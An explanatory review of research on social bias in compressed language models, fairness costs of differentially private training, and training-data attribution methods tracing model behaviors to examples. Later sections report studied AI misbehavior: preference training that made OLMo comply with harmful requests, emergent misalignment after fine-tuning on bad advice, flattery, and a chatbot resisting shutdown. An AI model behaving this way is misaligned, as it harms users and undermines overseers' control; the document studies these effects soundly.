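Most studies report averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. If ten answers become biased and ten others stop being biased, the average stays the same. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized versions of each on 13 datasets. Only 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and they fell about as often as they rose. Yet on one set of conversations, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score had not changed significantly. On some datasets, roughly half the changes reported by the paper's automatic classifier were false alarms, so those rates are upper limits.

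Quantization can also reduce biased answers for one group while increasing them for another. Hua and colleagues found that across the quantized versions of one Qwen2.5 model, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Their detailed results show that the wider range they attribute to a single model, from −14.1% to +18.6%, combines figures from different models.

Whether compression appears to increase bias also depends on the measure. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under seven kinds of quantization. One test paired stereotyped sentences with their reverses. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 73.4% of pairs at full precision and 66.7% at 3 bits, which looks like an improvement. But on ambiguous BBQ questions, the same model's bias score rose from 3.8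 to 13.0 on a scale that runs to 100. Qwen2.5 14B's score did not change.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that quantization made the models' writing less toxic. Some of these apparent improvements may just reflect lost ability, since the 3-bit Llama's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.1% to 42.6%.

Ferrara's study compares short answers with longer ones. After he compressed Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight to about one, it still refused 98% of directly harmful requests and got 97% of the ambiguous BBQ questions right. He then gave the compressed versions open-ended requests in eight languages and had other models check the answers for stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5, an independent judge, flagged 23.8% of answers at about 5 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits. The rate rose steadily with compression only under a small judge from the Qwen family, which flagged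 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%.

Both judges' figures did rise on another set of prompts, with the independent judge's going from 13.5% at 5 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits. But Ferrara reports no open-ended results for the uncompressed model, so the stereotypes in a quarter of the answers may have been there before quantization. The study therefore does not support its abstract's claim that more bias is the main side effect.

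A compressed model's labeled bit width can differ from the average number of bits it uses per weight. Ferrara measured the files and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen averaged 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" version averaged 2.8, because some parts stay at higher precision. Two studies of "4-bit" models may therefore have compressed them by quite different amounts.

### Does rounding create stereotypes or uncover them?

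Rath and Maliakkal believe that quantization uncovers stereotypes a model picked up from its pretraining text. On their account, later training teaches the model to answer "unknown", and rounding damages the effect of that training first.

The reported averages support the idea that compressed models fall back on stereotypes less well than claimed. From full precision to 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Stereotyped answers gained 6.7 of those 13.3 points, so the other 6.6 must have gone to the person who did not fit the stereotype. The models moved toward both people about equally, as if they were guessing, when falling back on stereotypes should have favored the stereotyped person. Mistral did choose the stereotype more often than blind guessing would, which is one time in three, but it already chose it on more than a quarter of the questions before compression.

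Ferrara's explanation requires no particular pull toward stereotypes. Suppose a model prefers "unknown" to a stereotyped answer by a margin m, and rounding shifts this margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The chance that the answer flips is

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Each bit removed doubles σ. If m is 2σ at 4 bits, the chance of a flip is 2.3%. At 3 bits the same margin is worth only one standard deviation, and the chance is 16%. An answer with a margin of 6σ at 4 bits would still flip only about once in 700 cases at 3 bits.

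This would explain why refusals survived compression, if safety training gives them wide margins, and why so much of the damage in Rath and Maliakkal's tests came between 4 and 3 bits. It also agrees with Hua and colleagues, who found that answers the model was unsure about changed 10% to 21% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most datasets. When they trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed.

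Rounding noise contains no information about social groups, so any stereotype that compression uncovers must rest on associations already in the weights. But the rounding also helps determine which answers flip and in which direction, and no one could predict those flips from the training data. A direct test would compare the quantized model's new answers with those the same model gave before its chat training, but Rath and Maliakkal tested only finished chat models.

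### Compressing with a bias term

A developer can also include bias in the rule for compressing the model. GPTQ, a common quantization method, rounds each layer's weights so that its outputs on sample text stay close to the originals. It minimizes ‖WX − W′X‖², where W is the original weights, W′ is the rounded weights and X is the sample text in numerical form.

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, use pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as a remark about women drivers and the same remark about men. If X₀ and X₁ are the two sentences, Fair-GPTQ adds this penalty:

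α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The penalty is large when the compressed layer responds differently to the two sentences, and α sets its strength. For pruning, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, add a slightly different term:

‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

Debias-SparseGPT penalizes a change in the difference between a layer's outputs for a pair of inputs, while Fair-GPTQ penalizes the difference itself. If the original layer's outputs are 4 units apart, the Debias-SparseGPT penalty is smallest when they stay 4 units apart after compression, and the Fair-GPTQ penalty is smallest when they become identical. Fair-GPTQ can therefore be used to try to reduce bias below the original model's level, while Debias-SparseGPT is only meant to stop pruning from adding bias.

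The table gives accuracy on UnQover, a set of questions about social groups to which the right answer is always "unknown".

| Model | Compression | Original | Ordinary method | With bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Quantized to 4 bits | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantized to 4 bits | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Quantized to 4 bits | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
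| Llama 3.1 8B | One weight in four removed | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | One weight in four removed | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |

The gains came with little loss of general ability. Mistral scored 1.7 points lower than with ordinary quantization on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Raising α, the strength of the penalty, from 0.1 to 0.25 increased Mistral's UnQover accuracy to 75.5%, but at 0.5 accuracy dropped to 39.5% and general ability also suffered.

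The pruned Llama's bias term is supposed to preserve the original model's differences between groups, yet the pruned model scored twice as well as the original. As on BBQ, a better score may only mean the model answers "unknown" more often in general. On BBQ questions that contain the answer, Fair-GPTQ reduced one model's bias about nationality and gender but increased its bias about disability and race.

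The sample text can matter more than the bias term. When Proskurina and colleagues removed two of every four weights from Qwen, UnQover accuracy was 28.5% with ordinary pruning and 24.9% with the bias term. When they added 256 ordinary conversations to the sentence pairs used as sample text, accuracy rose to 42.5% without the term and 47.3% with it.

### What private training costs rare groups

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data. It requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome of training. For a training method M, two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

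P(M(d) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how training uses each example's gradient, which is the adjustment to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. It shortens ("clips") every gradient above a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. This limits each person's influence on the model, so a group with few people has little combined influence.

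Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect of private training on handwritten digit recognition after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. If single examples had gradients of these lengths, clipping them to a length of 1 would shrink the gradients of the 8s by a factor of 12 and the others by a factor of less than 3. The noise added for privacy does further damage because a batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, whose combined signal is weak.

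Without privacy training, the network recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping alone reduced recognition of the 8s to 93%. Clipping and noise together reduced it to 77%, while the network still recognized 98% of the 2s.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced a tweet classifier's accuracy more on tweets in African American English. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model still did well on reptiles, one of the rarer classes in a test on photos of plants and animals.

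The privacy guarantee depends on a strict limit on each example's influence. Showing rare examples more often, as LeCun recommended for biased data, breaks that limit, so it is not a simple fix here.

A later paper, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), reports one test in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 points on the common classes and 68 points on the rare class. On two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) attributes the unequal drops in accuracy to large gradients, which clipping shortens most, and to closeness to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the model's answer. Tran and colleagues identify much the same two factors for pruning.

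The gap also depends on the private training method. PATE, an alternative to DP-SGD, trains several models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to teach a final one. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that PATE produces smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. Giving each group its own clipping limit has also reduced the disparities in experiments. However, this doesn't guarantee any particular level of fairness, and the developer must know which group each person belongs to.

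## How is a behavior traced to individual training examples?

The experiments described so far changed a whole dataset, loss function or network. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior, such as one harmful answer from a chatbot. If the estimates are right, a developer can find the examples behind an unwanted behavior and correct or delete them.

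### From retraining to a formula

The ideal test is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the two models. Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, which would mean 50,000 runs for the training set of CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. Few developers could afford to repeat even one full training run of a large language model.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics. Instead of retraining the model, they use calculus to work out how it would change if a training example counted very slightly more.

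Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss L over n examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At θ̂ the average loss is level, so the only slope, ε∇L(z, θ̂), comes from the extra term. The parameters then move until the slope of the average loss cancels the new one. How far they have to move depends on the curvature H, which is how quickly the slope of the average loss changes:

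change in θ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A behavior φ, such as the probability of a particular answer, changes by its own slope times this movement. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last term, the gradient of the example's loss, measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters and in which direction. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The change is largest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇φ, the gradient of the behavior, then gives the resulting change in behavior.

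Each training example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε, the change in its weight, to −1/n. The predicted effect of removal is therefore −1/n times the example's influence.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 under squared loss. The best θ is the mean, 4. If the behavior of interest is θ itself, its gradient is 1. The loss on the example 10 is (θ − 10)², so its gradient at θ = 4 is 2(4 − 10) = −12, and the curvature is 2. The influence of this example is −1 × ½ × (−12) = 6, so the predicted change in θ from removing it is −¼ × 6 = −1.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, so the actual change is −2.

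The estimate falls short because the formula still uses the curvature of all four examples when only three remain. This error would be negligible with 50,000 examples, unless a developer removed a large group of them. In the four-example case, removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the two separate estimates add up to a drop of only 1.25. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for group removals, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effects.

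Under absolute loss, the model is the median instead. Any number from 2 to 3 fits the four examples equally well, and the convention is to take the midpoint, 2.5.

| Example removed | Change in the mean | Influence estimate for the mean | Change in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Under squared loss, removing 10 moves the model's prediction six times as far as removing 3. Under absolute loss, every removal moves it equally far, and removing 3 lowers the prediction instead of raising it. An example's influence therefore depends on both the data and the objective. The formula cannot be used for the median, because Koh and Liang's derivation requires a smoothly curved loss and the absolute loss here is flat between 2 and 3.

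### Checking scores by retraining

All four estimates in the table are a quarter too small, yet they rank the examples correctly. The most common accuracy check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), measures only ranking. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each missing perhaps 1% of the examples, and retrain the model on each subset. They predict each result by adding up the scores of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real results. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

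Even this check can take hundreds of training runs (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *DATE-LM*), so researchers mostly use it on small models or short fine-tuning runs. It also tests random deletions, whereas a developer usually wants to delete the highest-scoring examples.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested that kind of deletion on language models fine-tuned on harmful advice. They retrained 12 times for each deletion, varying the starting values and the order of the data. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples reduced bad behavior more than removing a random fifth.

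### Approximations for large networks

The influence function has two problems in a deep network. The Hessian is very large, with a trillion entries for a network with only a million parameters. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but the loss of a deep network has many minima and training usually stops before reaching any of them.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) addresses the first problem by treating each layer separately and approximating its curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older method and far faster.

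Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's accuracy against a more modest target than retraining, namely how a finished model would respond to a small adjustment near its current parameters. They acknowledge that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. They expect the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex internal circuits. They also left out some of the models' parameters and could search only a fraction of the training text.

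TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the loss on a test example z′ and ask how much it fell each time training used the example z. In practice they estimate this from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

score(z, z′) = Σ over checkpoints of η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

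Here η is the learning rate. The score is high when the two gradients point the same way, because a step that improves the model on z then also improves it on z′.

In an idealized version, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in loss. This makes them real shares, unlike the percentages of blame discussed at the start, but none of the total is assigned to the objective or the architecture. The scores also depend on when each example came up in training. The idealized version assumes that training uses one example at a time and the simplest kind of update, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

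TracIn and the influence function can give the same example different scores without either being wrong, because they measure different things. The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the training data. If a dataset contains a bad example twice, removing one copy may change nothing, so both copies can get a low score. TracIn scores each copy by how much the loss on the output being traced fell when training used that copy.

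Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half when the ranking used influence functions. This shows that TracIn is good at finding unusual examples, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing an example.

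Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and other researchers introduced in 2022, use more computation to gain accuracy. The researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts the behavior based on which examples were included. A later method, TRAK, estimates a similar formula from the gradients of a few models, compressed by random projection to save memory. TRAK needs much less computation but is less accurate. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that existing methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only about 0.25 when random 1% subsets were removed from the training data of a small image classifier.

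### Following the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, scored 0.96 on the same test. It is one of the "unrolled" methods, which replay the recorded training run. It works backward from the final behavior through every update to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have altered the result. This calculation doesn't depend on training having reached a minimum. On a fine-tuning run of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell as the removed subsets grew to 20% of the data, for the same reason the estimates failed for 3 and 10 together.

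Each behavior needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A developer may accept this for one puzzling output, but a thousand outputs would take a thousand times as much compute, while the compute needed for TRAK or EK-FAC would hardly change. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this by trying to compute the scores for many behaviors together.

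MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures don't respond this way. One workaround is to start the calculation after the first few hundred steps, but then the earliest data get no score.

An unrolled method must also replay the optimizer used in training. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the correlation at the highest learning rate they tried was 0.37 for the gradient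 descent version and 0.73 for the AdamW version.

The corrected formula still failed when training took large steps. In a small image network, the correlation between its estimates and the true effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run.

Long runs, including the pretraining of language models, are therefore the hardest case. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of those numbers produced finite scores, but their LDS was about 0.2, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

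Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored only the examples in 100-step windows and reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.86 to 0.99. Simply comparing gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retrained models. But the windowed method measures only how a window's examples changed a model that earlier data had already shaped, so it cannot trace a behavior through all of pretraining.

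### Scoring with internal representations and concepts

Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into a list of numbers, called a representation. Some attribution methods compare these representations instead of gradients, because gradients for all the parameters are large and noisy.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RepT. For each example, RepT takes the model's representation just before the answer begins, together with the gradient showing how the representations should change to produce that answer. It then ranks training examples by their similarity to the unwanted output. To test RepT, Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data. On Llama-3-8B, all of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples were planted ones, compared with 45 for LESS, a gradient-similarity method, and 22 or 23 for the influence function.

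Finding planted training examples is easier than explaining a behavior of unknown origin. Planted examples closely resemble the outputs used to search for them, so a method can find them by resemblance alone.

A search based on a single output can also be misleading, because the output's incidental words bring up training examples on the same subject. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient of the output with the gradient of a concept, which is a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. They also tested shortcuts that ran more than 20 times faster but became less reliable when the training data differed greatly from the situations in which the behavior appeared.

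Concept methods depend on how well the chosen concept describes the behavior. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, modeled a chatbot's refusals with a linear formula over 75 interpretable features and scored training examples by how they would change that formula. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the formula predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, with 63.9% against 50%. Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, so even a crude formula can help choose training data, though it only partly explains the chatbot's behavior.

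### What a shared benchmark found

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to compare methods on practical tasks. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes WildGuard, a separate classifier that judges whether text is harmful without using the model under study. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one.

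| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The look-alikes led both attribution methods to flag many safe refusals by mistake. This also casts some doubt on RepT's nearly perfect results, because Li and colleagues mixed their harmful examples with ordinary instructions, as in the easier version.

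No method performed best on every task. Jiao and colleagues used scores to choose pretraining data for a one-billion-parameter model. Gradient similarity took 11 times the computation of random selection and raised average accuracy from 49.8% to 50.3% at the later of two stages. A simple classifier of educational quality reached 50.6% with almost no extra computation.

Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues consistently swapped names in the relevant training documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that a search for shared words would often miss the source. On Llama 3.2 1B, gradient similarity placed 58% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 24% for word matching.

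### Would another training run give the same scores?

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different models, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the error of a prediction f̂ into two parts, where f is the behavior of a retrained model and E is the average over training runs:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

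A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between runs, which no method can attribute to the data because the data did not change. MAGIC removes this variation by fixing the starting values and the order, so its scores explain one particular run.

Those scores may be of little use in another training run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. A developer who deletes the worst-scoring blocks and retrains from a new starting point may not get the predicted improvement.

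The results for whole categories of data were more stable. In repeated runs, worked arithmetic examples and bare facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then deleted one category at a time and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Some of that effect may be due to the test problems having the same format as the worked examples.

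Paulo and colleagues found much better agreement between runs, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. They fine-tuned a model that had already learned most of what it knew, and they compared gradients at the end of training rather than following every step. Both choices probably made the scores more stable. Scores from different models agreed less, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for most models on car advice and sometimes below zero on career and educational advice.

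### When methods disagree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how closely 12 of these methods agree. The four families of methods they tested use gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent the meaning of text, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 random training documents in each case.

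A further test measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, only the word-overlap and text-meaning methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Full rankings from gradient methods and text-meaning methods were almost uncorrelated.

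Methods in the same family can also agree less than they appear to. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other's selections well, but their full rankings had almost no correlation. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight turns a reversed ranking into a correct prediction, so two methods could pass the test while ranking documents in opposite orders.

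Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the highest-ranked documents, so their results cannot show which family is right. The results do show that a list of "influential" examples depends heavily on the method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

### What a perfect score would still leave out

Suppose a method predicted every retraining result perfectly. It would still answer only questions about data. Ilyas and Engstrom treat a model's behavior as

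φ(A(d))

where d is the weight on each training example, A is the learning algorithm and φ measures the behavior. A includes the architecture, the optimizer and every other part of the training setup. Attribution varies d and holds A fixed.

The two-group model, for example, has one parameter and is trained on 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. The influence function predicts that removing one group A example would lower group B's loss by about 0.002, and that removing one group B example would raise it by about 0.016. A developer would correctly conclude that group A's examples make the model fit group B worse.

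A model with a separate parameter for each group, trained on the same 100 examples, fits every example perfectly, so every gradient and influence score is zero. The first set of scores did not show that a second parameter would solve the problem. The data still matter even though the new scores are zero, because without any examples from group B, training would never adjust that group's parameter.

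A high score that retraining confirms is good evidence that an example helped cause a behavior under one particular setup. It cannot show that the data were the only cause, because the method doesn't vary the objective or architecture. The most influential examples can also change with the setup, such as the size of the model. Grosse and colleagues found that the texts with the most influence on a chatbot's refusal to be shut down shared words with the refusal in a model with 810 million parameters, but shared themes with it in a model with 52 billion.

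The mathematics behind MAGIC can partly fill this gap, because it can also be used to calculate the effect of a small change in other choices made before training, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters. But depth changes only in whole layers, so measuring its effect still requires training a second model.

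## How much of a language model's bad behavior comes from its data?

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting AI models, takes a strong version of the data view in *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026). It holds that data set the limit on what a model can achieve, and that architecture, settings and computing power only determine how close the model gets to that limit. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers changed part of a language model's training data, retrained the model and saw an unwanted behavior decrease.

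### A habit that came from preference data

After pretraining a chatbot and fine-tuning it on example answers, many developers add preference training. This uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected. In a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss falls as the model makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, along with copies of the models saved between training stages. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared these copies for OLMo 2 and found that preference training had made the model comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how they traced this change to the training data. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they computed the difference between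 the model's internal representations of the accepted and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by how well this difference matched the change in the model's behavior. In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for something harmful or explicit, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

The two researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference training from the same saved copy, and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests from real conversations. The answers in the preference pairs came from 20 language models, so the researchers could also remove all the answers from particular models.

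| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

Removing about 8% of the pairs eliminated most of the habit without noticeably lowering the model's math or instruction-following scores. This is strong evidence that those pairs helped cause the habit. The experiment is also more realistic than most tests of attribution methods, because nobody had planted the harmful examples.

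The three figures add up to 225%, so they can't be separate shares of the bad behavior. Removing a pair only stops the model from training on it, but swapping its labels also trains the model on the opposite preference, so the 78% includes the benefit of many extra examples of refusing. Removing four models' answers probably discarded far more data. If all 20 models had written equally many answers, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one of the four. Four ways of ranking the models also gave four different sets to remove, and the 84% appears to come from the most effective set.

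Several of the 20 models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Ai2 labeled the highest-scoring answer as accepted and one of the others, picked at random, as rejected. The fault may therefore come from the grader or its rubric. These labels are part of both the data and the objective, as in the hospital system that predicted cost instead of illness. Goodfire did not report trying a different rubric, or a different method of preference training on the same pairs.

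Goodfire has also studied Olmo 3, a newer model with about 260,000 pairs in its preference data. Preference training again made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs. The analysis also found a behavior that few people would think to test for. The model would now write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

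Before training, Goodfire predicted which behaviors would become stronger or weaker, and it reports that the predictions matched what the models learned with an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. This figure describes only one method of training, so it does not show that the data are 90% responsible. Goodfire's fixes only partly removed two other habits, inventing web links and flattering people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Some of the fixes changed the training process instead of the dataset, so even removing the habits completely would not have shown that the data alone were at fault.

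### Odd answers from accidental patterns

When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Its answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the arithmetic. In 20 attempts at each question, Haiku always rejected the sum when asked "Does 2+5=7?" and never rejected it when asked "Would 2+5=7?"

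Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, attribute such answers to how developers assemble the data used after pretraining. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to encourage one behavior, and each dataset has its own accidental patterns. A model can then learn to link a surface feature of a prompt with a particular kind of answer.

Claude's training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, Ai2's version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered with computer code when a question merely used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

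A correlation like this does not prove that the dataset caused the habit, so Murray and colleagues retrained the model to test two other cases. Tülu 3 tended to end its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct," a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When they left the phrase out of the fine-tuning data, the model never used it, which is strong evidence that the data caused this harmless habit.

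Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of them deny false claims about inventions, for example that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples reduced this error, but so did keeping them and adding examples in which the model accepted true claims. Either way, the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

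Every one of those denials was accurate, but the data contained too few true claims in the same format. A model could therefore fit the data equally well by checking the facts or by denying any claim about an invention, and training favored the second. Charles Isbell made this point about inductive bias during the PULSE argument.

Later training also affected how strong these habits were. Murray and colleagues followed three of them through preference training and reinforcement learning. The habits grew or shrank unpredictably, but they generally did not disappear. Model size made less difference. Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the same examples, and all three picked up the habits, although the smallest did so most consistently.

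### Broad misbehavior from narrow bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and other narrow datasets. Correct versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so the content of the examples matters.

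Paulo and colleagues asked which of the bad examples matter most. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the team counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. They also computed influence scores for the training examples and retrained the model on different selections of them.

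| Examples used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | 45% |
| All but a random fifth | about 45% |
| All but the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| All but the least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Fine-tuning on bad advice caused nearly all of the model's misalignment, since more than 95% of its answers were acceptable beforehand. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only 5 points, because the remaining four-fifths were enough to have almost the same effect. A random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced about as much misalignment as the full set. The result of deleting part of a repetitive dataset is therefore weak evidence of the whole dataset's effect.

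The rise to almost 55% shows that the least influential examples were diluting the others. Training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model, but their advice tended to be milder. One recommended a beginner's course to an experienced engineer, whereas a highly influential example told a marketer to avoid all courses and post on social media at random.

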